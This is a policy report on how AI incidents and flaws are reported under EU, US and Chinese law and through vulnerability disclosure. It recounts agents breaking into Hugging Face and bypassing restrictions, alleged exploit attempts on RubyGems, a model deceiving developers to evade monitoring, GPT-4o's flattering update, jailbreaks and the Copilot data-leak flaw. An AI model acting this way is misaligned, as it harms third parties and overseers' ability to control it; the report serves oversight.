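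It is unclear whether OpenAI ever formally reported the wiki incident to the Commission. On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered questions about the wiki and told reporters, "We have indeed received an incident report". The Next Web took this to mean a report about the wiki, and added that Regnier would not say when it had arrived. On 18 September, however, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, or one of the outlets may be wrong. Euractiv's account is somewhat more convincing because it is later and distinguishes between the incidents.

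In the same article, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report on a third incident. In May, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, an online software registry, and researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI called the activity harmless and could not confirm the allegation. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly.

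In both main incidents, outsiders publicized the problem before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI's own agents had caused it. A provider is less able to notice unfair hiring decisions in a product that another company built and a third company uses.

### Why it was unclear whether OpenAI had to report

OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal research model it had never released. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research or development before release.

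But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. It was already on sale in Europe, so its provider had a duty to report serious incidents, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out. The exemption for testing before release does not fit a released model very well. The case for a duty to report therefore depends partly on how much Sol contributed, and OpenAI has the best evidence of that.

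A company may also lose the exemption if it puts an unreleased model to work. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A model that helps OpenAI's staff in Dublin with their daily work might therefore count, while the same model being tested in a California laboratory probably would not. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has publicly addressed how this applies to the agents on the wiki.

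The other dispute is over whether the Hugging Face attack caused the kind of harm that must be reported. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that it arguably does not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's guidelines add cybersecurity breaches but aren't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, consider the attack reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI had also signed the Code, which explicitly lists cyberattacks, so it could hardly argue that a break-in at another company was too minor to report.

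The wiki incident is a weaker case for a duty to report. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, apart from the administrator's lost time. The Code has no deadline for this kind of event (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). It asks for data on near misses only when they are connected to a serious incident that the provider is already reporting.

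This gap matters more to downstream companies than the exemption for unreleased models, because they mostly use released models and want to hear about odd behaviour before it harms anyone. If a provider found the diploma fault in its own tests, before any employer had used the new version, it would have no incident to report.

### California and New York

The US company also has duties at home. As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). By the end of November 2026, several US states had passed reporting laws, but no federal law clearly required such reports, according to Fischer and Presta.

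| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect at the beginning of 2027 |
| Who reports | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers of the most advanced models |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if people are in imminent danger | The state, which is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services |
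| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 with a 72-hour limit. New York's and Illinois's deadlines are much shorter than California's 15 days, but all three states define a "critical safety incident" the same way, and few events are likely to meet that definition.

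Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied that definition to the Hugging Face break-in. Three of its four categories require actual harm, and one of those three requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must take place outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models bypassed restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. They were being tested on cyberattacks rather than deception, so any deception arguably took place outside a test designed to provoke it. The higher risk of catastrophe was the hardest condition to satisfy, because the damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

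They object mainly that a developer need not report until it has established these facts, even though the purpose of a report is to establish them. They propose that developers also report unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous new abilities and failures of safety measures. To limit the extra work, a developer could send a short notice first and the details later. This seems a reasonable exchange, since developers currently have to report little more than a date and a brief summary.

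A hiring model that rejects foreign diplomas would almost certainly fall outside all three laws. Even if an incident were reportable, the report would do little for a deployer in Belgium, because it would go to state authorities. California is to publish only an anonymised yearly summary. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies, and note that some state laws restrict sharing what developers disclose about their internal use of models. The EU can share such information with authorities abroad under a confidentiality agreement, so an American official might learn of an incident from the EU, but the employer would not be included in that exchange.

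### What companies disclose when no rule names the incident

Voluntary disclosure has a mixed record. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. But when one of its agents breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company took a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In mid-September it announced an internal framework for faster reporting and disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models.

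Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported fewer than 2% of AI incidents in their filings with the US securities regulator. They also checked which kinds of harm the filings mention. Companies must use these filings to disclose risks that matter to investors, but no rule specifically requires them to describe AI incidents.

The researchers took 9,001 incidents from three public databases and kept the 1,901 for which a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. They sorted harms into 24 types and checked whether the company's filings mentioned the relevant type. For 950 of the incidents, neither the earlier filings nor the next one mentioned it. In the other half, the match can be very loose, because a general warning that AI may produce false information counts as covering a particular chatbot's false answer.

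Filings covered the type of harm in 67% of cases where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2% of cases of harm to society, such as disinformation. Of 82 discrimination incidents at companies that had not mentioned discrimination by AI before, only one led the company to disclose that risk. Companies have become more forthcoming about risks in general, with the share of incidents whose type they never mentioned falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

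Companies that only used an AI system had mentioned the relevant risk before 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that only provided one. The researchers suggest that companies using AI may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss AI-specific risks such as unannounced changes by the provider.

The study covers model providers less fully. The researchers linked each incident to the companies that provided or used the AI system, but not to the supplier of the model inside it. The results stayed the same when they added those suppliers. They also left out companies that did not file with the regulator, including OpenAI, which the databases connect to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

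## How does cybersecurity divide the work between suppliers and users?

Software companies have long dealt with faults in components they did not make. One company maintains a component, others build it into their products, and thousands of organisations use those products. When somebody finds a security flaw in the component, companies follow an established routine for who tells whom and in what order. Part of that routine has been compulsory under EU law since September 2026. The routine covers vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses an attacker can exploit, so it would not apply to a recruitment model that simply starts judging applicants unfairly.

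### From a private report to an installed fix

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Two international standards describe the vendor's part. ISO/IEC 29147 (2018) covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes warnings, and ISO/IEC 30111 (2019) covers how the vendor handles those reports internally. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017), from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, also covers the people who find flaws and those who install the fixes.

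1. A finder, often an outside researcher, notices the flaw and gathers enough evidence for someone else to reproduce it.
2. The finder reports it privately to the vendor. If the vendor does not answer, or the flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator such as CERT/CC or a national security team can step in.
3. The vendor confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is and looks for the cause.
4. The vendor develops and tests a fix while everyone involved keeps the details private.
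5. The vendor publishes the fix with a notice that lists the affected versions. The notice usually carries a CVE number, an identifier that lets everybody refer to the same flaw.
6. Users install the fix.

The private period has a limit, because a vendor that could keep a flaw secret indefinitely would have little reason to fix it quickly. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, allows 90 days. Both may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw.

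Publication also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. A user who ignores the update may therefore be in more danger after the notice than before it. The CERT guide calls the people who install fixes "deployers" and treats their work as a separate stage.

### When many products share a flaw

The routine is harder to follow when the flaw is in a shared component. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, covers such cases in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). It advises vendors to know their suppliers and the companies that depend on their products before anything goes wrong, and to agree on a common publication date. If the component's maker publishes the flaw alone, attackers learn of it while products that use the component are still unprotected.

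In practice, the work divides roughly like this:

| Task | Component's maker | Product's maker | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive and pass on reports | Takes reports from finders and product makers | Takes reports from finders and customers, and tells the component's maker | Tells the product's maker about suspicious behaviour |
| Limit the danger | Suggests temporary protection | Blocks the flaw in its own code where possible | Switches off the affected feature, or the whole product |
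| Repair | Corrects the component | Builds the corrected component into the product and tests it | Installs the update and checks that it worked |
| Inform | Warns product makers, often privately at first | Warns its customers | Tells people whose data has leaked, where the law requires it |

Keeping a secret among many companies is difficult. In June 2017 Google told Intel, AMD and Arm about the processor flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown, and the companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. Outsiders worked out much of what the flaws were from changes to public code, so the companies had to publish on 3 January instead.

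Somebody also has to decide who learns of a flaw before the public does. Large cloud companies and operating system makers are usually included because they can protect many people quickly. A small Dutch recruitment company would probably learn of the flaw from the public notice, on the same day as attackers.

The product's maker has the most useful role for imported AI because it hears from customers the component's maker has never dealt with and knows which component it used. In cybersecurity, the product's maker ordinarily tells the supplier when a component may be at fault, but the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems do not expressly require the Dutch company to tell the US company about a possible fault in its model.

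### A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Users have nothing to install when the vendor can fix a flaw on its own servers. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of Aim Security, reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. The flaw could have let an outsider obtain company information that Copilot could read, without an employee clicking on anything.

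Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on its servers in May. In June it disclosed the flaw, rated it critical, and told customers they did not need to do anything. It said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. Aim Labs published its own account at about the same time.

Copilot ran on OpenAI's models, but the researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft, whose product controlled what the model could read and where its answers could go. Microsoft could therefore fix the flaw without waiting for a new model. The Dutch company might be able to do the same for a security flaw in its recruitment tool.

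A repair on the server protects every customer at once, including those who never read security notices. But for about four months, customers didn't know they might want to restrict Copilot's access to their most sensitive files. Microsoft's silence was defensible, because telling customers would have risked telling attackers too. Afterwards, customers depended largely on Microsoft's word that nobody had exploited the flaw.

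Microsoft could also have chosen not to disclose the flaw. Since 2024 it has issued CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install. Without that policy, a company using Copilot might never have learned that its files had been exposed.

### Telling the maker of a component

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA, 2024) legally requires much of this practice for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that markets the product under its own name.

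Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component and deal with the flaw in its own product. If it has written a fix for the component, it must share the code or documentation with the maintainer. The rule covers open-source components, whose maintainers may be volunteers who have no contract with the manufacturer.

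The Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 sets some limits on this duty. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer need not report a flaw if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows, if the component has no maintainer, or if the manufacturer no longer relies on the original maintainer for new versions and security fixes. A company that maintains its own copy of a component could therefore fix a flaw without telling the original maintainer, even though other users of the original may have the same problem.

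The manufacturer must also have a policy for coordinated disclosure and a contact point where users can report flaws, and the contact point may not rely only on automated tools. It must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Providers of AI models usually retire versions much sooner, so a manufacturer that builds a model into a product may have to replace the model several times during the support period.

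All these duties start on 11 December 2027. Until then, the CRA does not require reporting a flaw upstream, though doing so is good practice and a contract may require it.

### The 24-hour warning

The reporting duties in Article 14 started earlier, on 11 September 2026. They apply to actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission. They also apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as an attack that plants malicious code in it.

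| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

A manufacturer that becomes aware of an exploited flaw at 9 a.m. on Monday must send the warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the fix takes 60 days, the final report is due 14 days later. The manufacturer counts as aware once it has made a first assessment and is reasonably certain of what has happened. An unconfirmed email from a stranger therefore does not trigger the deadlines, though ignoring it would be risky.

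The first deadline is much shorter than the AI Act's usual 15 days for a serious incident, but the early warning can be very brief. The manufacturer mainly has to identify the event and, if it knows them, the EU countries where the product is available. For an incident, it must also state whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act.

The CRA's reporting duty covers products sold before the regulation applied, and Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. The AI Act, by contrast, exempts older systems from its reporting duty.

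Under the July guidance, a manufacturer must report a flaw in a shared component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. If 50 products contain the component and attackers have exploited the flaw in two of them, only the makers of those two must report. The makers of the other 48 may report voluntarily. From December 2027, they must still deal with the flaw and tell the component's maker about it, if it does not already know.

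### One report for the whole EU

Manufacturers send these reports through a single website run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Each report goes to ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) at the same time. That team normally passes it on without delay to its counterparts in every EU country where the product is available.

The Dutch company would therefore report a security flaw once, instead of separately in each country as under the AI Act.

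A manufacturer normally reports to the national team in the country where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. For a manufacturer with no establishment in the EU, ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* give this order: the country of its authorised representative, then of its importer, then of its distributor, and finally the country with the most users. A foreign company therefore always has somewhere to report, even if it has no staff in Europe.

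The website opened on the day the duty began, but it is available only in English. Large companies cannot connect their own systems to it, so somebody has to fill in each report by hand. Its 72-hour counter starts from the early warning and can show a report as overdue too soon. If the site is down, the manufacturer waits until it is working again but can call the national team in the meantime.

Users and independent researchers cannot yet report through the site, and ENISA tells them to contact a national team directly. If a user or researcher reports an exploited flaw or a severe incident, the team must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. A Belgian employer that could not get an answer from a software maker would therefore have an official intermediary. The AI Act's fallback rule does not clearly provide one.

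The CRA also requires the manufacturer to tell affected users about an exploited vulnerability or severe incident and how they can protect themselves. If the manufacturer does not do so in time, the national team may inform users itself. Model providers have no comparable duty to warn deployers under the AI Act.

Companies may not face fines for missed reports until December 2027, because the article on penalties is not among those that took effect early, as ComplexDiscovery points out. Small companies may need the extra year. Incident response and product maintenance were the weakest areas in an ENISA survey of small and medium-sized companies, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026).

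### Does the law cover a model behind an API?

A model that customers reach only through an API is generally not a product under the CRA. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that to count as a product, software has to be received by the customer and run on the customer's side, for example by downloading or installing it. The CRA covers software on a remote server only if a product needs that software for one of its functions and the product's manufacturer developed the software or had it developed.

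| Arrangement | What the CRA covers |
|---|---|
| The employer opens the Dutch recruitment tool in a web browser | Normally neither the tool nor the US model |
| The employer installs the Dutch tool, which sends CVs to the US model | The installed program and the Dutch company's own server software that it needs, but not the US company's general model |
| The US company sells an app that depends on its own model | The app, and the remote software that runs the model for it |
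| The Dutch company sells a program with a downloaded model inside it | The program, including its components |

By the same reasoning, Copilot is probably covered when it works inside an installed copy of Word, but probably not when someone uses it only in a browser. The 2025 flaw would not have required a report in either case, because Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

The CRA defines software as computer code, which clearly covers the program that runs a downloaded model but may not cover the model's weights, which are a file of numbers. A free download can still count as a commercial supply if its maker uses it to earn money from other services. Alibaba gives away model weights and charges for running models on its cloud, so it might be a manufacturer under the CRA if weights count as software.

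If the Dutch company sells an installed program, it must assess the risks of relying on the US model and build protection into the program, even though the CRA does not cover the model directly. Article 13(6) may not require it to report a flaw in the model to the US company, because a rented service may not be a "component". That would be an unfortunate gap, since only the US company could repair the model for everyone.

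Another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, requires medium-sized and large cloud companies to manage security risks and report significant incidents. The directive covers the security of the companies' services and networks, and does not replace the CRA's rules on telling a supplier about a particular flaw.

### The link to the AI Act

Some products covered by the CRA are also high-risk AI systems, so the AI Act applies to them too. Under Article 12 of the CRA, a manufacturer can use its CRA compliance to show that it meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The manufacturer must meet the CRA's essential requirements, and its EU declaration of conformity must show that the product reaches the level of protection the AI Act requires.

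The July 2026 amendments put the same rule into Article 42(3) of the AI Act. The recitals to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) say this is meant to make the link between the two laws easier to see, without changing how they work together. The rule saves a manufacturer from proving the same security measures twice. It does not cover accuracy or fairness, and it does not merge the reporting duties.

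Suppose an attacker breaks into an installed recruitment program and makes it reject applicants from one ethnic group. Once both sets of rules apply, the Dutch company could have to give warning of the attack within 24 hours and separately report the discrimination to the authority that supervises AI. In June 2026 the European Commission was working on guidance about the overlap, including incident reporting, and tentatively aimed to adopt it by the end of the year.

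### When the supplier is in China

China's reporting rule applies much earlier in the life of a flaw, whether or not anyone has exploited it and usually before a fix exists. The *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, in force since 1 September 2021, require providers of software and hardware in China to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The report must include the product, the version and the flaw's technical characteristics.

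The EU also collects information about unfixed flaws. While lawmakers were negotiating the CRA, many security experts objected because they feared that a government database of such flaws would attract spies and thieves. The final text limits this risk by requiring reports only once attackers are using a vulnerability or a severe incident has occurred. It also lets a national team delay forwarding a report on security grounds.

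A Chinese manufacturer that sells in Europe is subject to both systems. The CRA may require it to report a vulnerability to ENISA and a European CSIRT within 24 hours. Both are foreign organisations, and the Chinese regulations forbid giving unpublished vulnerability information to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. The ban appears among the rules for people and organisations that find or collect vulnerabilities, so it may not bind a manufacturer reporting on its own product. A cautious company might still ask the Chinese authorities first and miss the European deadline.

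European companies can trigger the Chinese rule too. From December 2027, a German manufacturer that finds a flaw in a Chinese component must tell the component's maker. The maker then has two days to report it to the ministry. If the repair takes six weeks, the Chinese government will know how the flaw works for most of that time, while other European users of the component will not know the flaw exists.

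Under the July guidance, as Addleshaw Goddard summarises it, manufacturers should use a supplier's established reporting channels, particularly where early disclosure would increase the risk. These channels do not help when the supplier's government requires the disclosure. The German company's best protection is to have a temporary defence ready for its customers when it reports the flaw. If it maintains its own copy of the component and no longer relies on the Chinese maker, it may not have to report the flaw to the maker.

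Users of finished products from China can turn to the EU importer, which is closer to them than the manufacturer. Under Article 19 of the CRA, also from December 2027, an importer that learns of a vulnerability must tell the manufacturer, and must immediately tell the authorities if the risk is significant. It must also tell the authorities if non-technical factors, which could include the laws that bind the supplier, suggest a significant risk. But an API or a set of downloaded weights may reach a European company without an importer.

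### What the Chinese rule has changed

Alibaba Cloud's suspension is good evidence that China enforces the duty to report. In November 2021 an engineer at the company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging component used in software around the world. As coordinated disclosure recommends, the engineer reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. In December the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

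Evidence that the Chinese state uses the reports for attacks is weaker. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Cary and Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, traces how the ministry's database shares reports with other bodies, including some with ties to China's main civilian intelligence service. This shows that intelligence officers could obtain the information, but not that they used a particular report to break into a particular system.

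Microsoft went a little further in its *Digital Defense Report 2022*, saying that the first full year of the reporting rule had probably led to more attacks by China-based groups using previously unknown flaws. The timing fits, but these groups also have their own skilled researchers, and outsiders can rarely tell where an attacker learned of a flaw.

The rule has also affected what foreign suppliers tell Chinese companies. Microsoft gives selected security firms early details of flaws so they can prepare protection for their customers. In August 2025, Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to firms in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. The change followed attacks on its SharePoint software that Microsoft attributed partly to Chinese state groups. Those firms now get a general written description when Microsoft publishes the fix, so their customers,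 including any outside China, may wait longer for protection.

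## Does vulnerability disclosure work when the fault is the model's behaviour?

Vulnerability disclosure partly works when the fault is the model's behaviour. Reporting a fault privately, confirming it and warning customers makes as much sense for bias in a recruitment tool as for a security flaw. But security teams can usually agree on what counts as a flaw, and a vendor can often fix it without changing much else. When a model makes false statements, discriminates or gives harmful advice, people may disagree about whether the behaviour is a fault, and fixing it can change the model's answers to unrelated questions.

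### OpenAI's flattering update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how a company handles a fault in a model's behaviour when it controls both the model and the product. No attacker was involved. OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

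Users helped to expose the problem, although their ratings had probably contributed to it. Users who tried the update before its release liked it, and OpenAI gave their approval more weight than its expert testers' doubts. The company changed its mind after the release because of user feedback and its own monitoring. OpenAI's account mentions no formal report from an outside researcher.

The 24-hour rollback reached free accounts first, and The Decoder (2025) reported that paying users would get the old version back later on 29 April.

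OpenAI's first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, told users that the update had been too flattering and that they were back on an earlier version. OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May. Willison (2025) found the first notice "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

A security notice normally lists the affected versions. Here both versions were called GPT-4o, so anyone who had made an important decision on the model's advice had to work out from the dates which version had given it. OpenAI did promise to block future releases over behaviour problems and to explain known limitations when it announces an update.

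### What counts as a fault?

OpenAI could hardly defend the flattery, because it had published the Model Spec describing how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document has an entire section against sycophancy. When a developer publishes such rules, anyone who reports a fault can point to the rule the model breaks.

The Belgian employer may have no such rule to cite. Anti-discrimination law limits how the employer may treat applicants, but does not set the score that the US company's model should give a particular CV. Other failures are hard to define too. Every language model sometimes makes false statements, so one wrong answer proves little unless the provider has promised a maximum error rate. Advice about a dose of medicine that is suitable for a nurse may endanger a patient. An agent that exceeds its task is an easier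 case, because its permissions set a limit. If it may only read applications but starts sending rejection letters, its log will record the breach.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee) defines a flaw as behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. This gives both sides the same document to consult, but it also rewards a provider for describing its model vaguely. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes breaches of implicit policies on safety, security and other undesirable effects. This definition covers the diplomas, but leaves more room for argument about what the policy is.

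A model provider may also be unable to judge how serious a fault is. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vision system that confuses red and green, which matters far more in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout. The Dutch company knows what its tool is for, so it is better placed than the US company to write the missing standard. It could require, for instance, that pairs of CVs that differ only in the country of the diploma score within two points of each other on average.

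### Proving a fault that comes and goes

A security researcher normally sends the vendor a set of steps that reproduce the fault. Because a language model's answers vary, the same steps may produce the fault on one run and not on the next. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects a certain applicant in 5% of runs. If the runs are independent, an engineer who repeats the application 20 times has about a 36% chance of seeing no rejection. With 100 runs, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

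A useful report therefore gives a rate and the number of runs behind it, and identifies the model precisely. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and mode, how the user reached the model, and the user's location. Most of the reporting forms the researchers examined ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

### A repair can change other answers

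A programmer can fix many software flaws by correcting a particular piece of code. But a model's behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, so there may be no single part to correct. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in an early report that patches for machine-learning flaws often work only partially and can make a system more expensive or less accurate.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more optimistic about jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. They write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Both views can be true, because a company can block a known technique without removing the weakness that made it possible.

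Retraining the US company's model to accept foreign diplomas might change how it treats career breaks or older applicants. GPT-4o's flattery similarly arose from changes meant to improve other things. After a repair, the Dutch company therefore has to repeat its tests for every group it cares about, not only the one in the complaint.

This also weakens the usual publication deadline, which pressures a vendor to finish a fix, because a model provider may have no complete fix. Bieringer and colleagues propose that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which providers can use to strengthen their next version. That could work for a steady stream of minor security problems, but it would be far too slow for applicants who are losing interviews now.

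There is less reason to keep unfair behaviour secret, because an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a model marks down foreign diplomas, and other employers who knew this could check their own shortlists. The US company would still need a few days to confirm the report, because a false alarm could make customers abandon a sound tool.

### When several companies' models have the same flaw

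A company can find out whether its ordinary software has a known flaw by checking whether it contains the faulty component. But AI models from different companies can have the same weakness without sharing any component, because their makers trained them on similar data or designed them in similar ways. A list of a product's components would not reveal this weakness, so somebody has to test each model.

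Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Finding the cause is also hard. Bieringer and colleagues explain that a security weakness in a model may come from the training data, reused weights or the surrounding code, and that proving which is responsible may be impossible. That makes it easier for each team or company to assume the problem belongs to another.

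Some faults don't spread like this. In the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, even models from the same company differed in how they treated candidates' names. A report of discrimination by one model is a good reason to test the others, but not to assume they share the fault.

### The limits of a CVE number

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, to leak secrets, alter data or a system without permission, or stop a service from working). Under the rules, behaviour with no security impact should not get a CVE number. A method of bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique should not get one either, which may exclude many tricks for evading a model's safety filters.

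The organisations that assign CVE numbers are not allowed to refuse one merely because the product uses AI. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot received a number because it could have let an outsider obtain company files. Bad legal advice from Copilot to an employee would not have qualified, even if it had cost the company more than a leak.

The rules also allow a flaw into the catalogue when the supplier disagrees. The supplier usually gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme decides whether a vulnerability exists, and can have another organisation assign the number. If the flaw is not yet public and the supplier denies that it exists, the finder can start a dispute. A published record can carry a "disputed" label with an explanation. A flaw can also get a number when no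 fix exists.

A separate identifier for behavioural faults seems more realistic than extending the CVE programme to cover them. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) explored what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers, but the programme now has more pressing concerns. More than 700 people registered for its forum on AI in July 2026, and the published notes (CVE Program, 2026) are mainly about AI tools that find software bugs and the people who struggle to process all the reports. Adding reports of discrimination by models would increase that load and require knowledge of employment law, which few security teams have.

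### "Expected behaviour" and "the customer's job"

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no public reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI faults. The table combines the CVE rules with their counts of how often the policies list each type of fault as accepted or excluded.

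| Failure | Can it get a CVE number? | Companies' policies |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | Normally not | Accepted once, excluded 6 times |
| Discrimination | Normally not | No separate count |
| Harmful advice | Normally not | Harmful or insecure output: accepted 10 times, excluded 12 times |
| An agent exceeding its task | Yes, if an attacker can exploit it. Unclear if the agent goes wrong by itself | Authorisation flaws: accepted 8 times, never excluded |

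Seven companies exclude some AI faults because the model is behaving as expected. Skyscanner, for example, regards some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Eight want evidence of a measurable impact, and five exclude faults that people cannot reliably reproduce. Google rejects jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and may not be feasible to prevent completely. Amazon treats false statements as a matter of responsible use, with no clear security impact to verify.

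These reasons make sense for a security team that pays for each valid report. If it paid for every wrong answer from a chatbot, it would soon have no time for reports about stolen data. A company may still accept reports it won't pay for. Google, for example, sends reports of harmful content and abuse to separate channels.

But the reasons don't fit a recruitment tool well. The user is the employer, and the person harmed is an applicant who never had a session. "Expected behaviour" also describes how a model works, not whether an employer can safely use it.

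NVIDIA, which supplies AI chips and software, puts the responsibility on the companies that build applications. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* classes bias as a statistical property of models and says customers must deal with it when they design their applications. NVIDIA would consider a CVE number for a model mainly if someone had deliberately poisoned the training data. Otherwise, it argues, a number would only repeat that all models have such weaknesses.

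This argument is good for weaknesses that really are universal, but less convincing for an overnight update. If version 12 of a model marks down foreign diplomas and version 11 does not, customers who received a notice naming version 12 would know exactly what to avoid. The Dutch company can reasonably accept that it must protect applicants from a known bias, but it has to know about the bias first.

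Published policies do not show how companies handle individual reports, but Piao and colleagues cite one earlier team that reported the same weakness to the makers of several commercial language models. The team received little response, and most makers had not fixed the weakness when the team published its work.

### Three proposals for reporting AI flaws

In 2025 Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and co-authors from Stanford and other institutions published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) sets out the paper's three proposals.

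- **A standard report.** Finders would use the same template for every developer and follow rules of good conduct, such as protecting users' privacy and doing them no harm.
- **Legal protection.** Companies would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, or close their accounts.
- **A coordination centre.** A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to the developers it concerns and keep a public record of known flaws and the efforts to fix them.

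The centre matters most in the Belgian case. The employer already has a reason to complain and little fear of a lawsuit, but it may not know which model the tool uses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a centre could label reports and let organisations subscribe by label. Meta might subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. If customers could also subscribe, the Dutch company would be warned of other people's complaints about its US supplier's model. The AI Act does not clearly require the supplier to give that warning.

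Longpre and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that a centre's collection of unfixed flaws could attract attackers, and that any definition of a reportable flaw depends on judgements about how AI should behave. Small companies might also lack the staff to process the reports.

### What exists now

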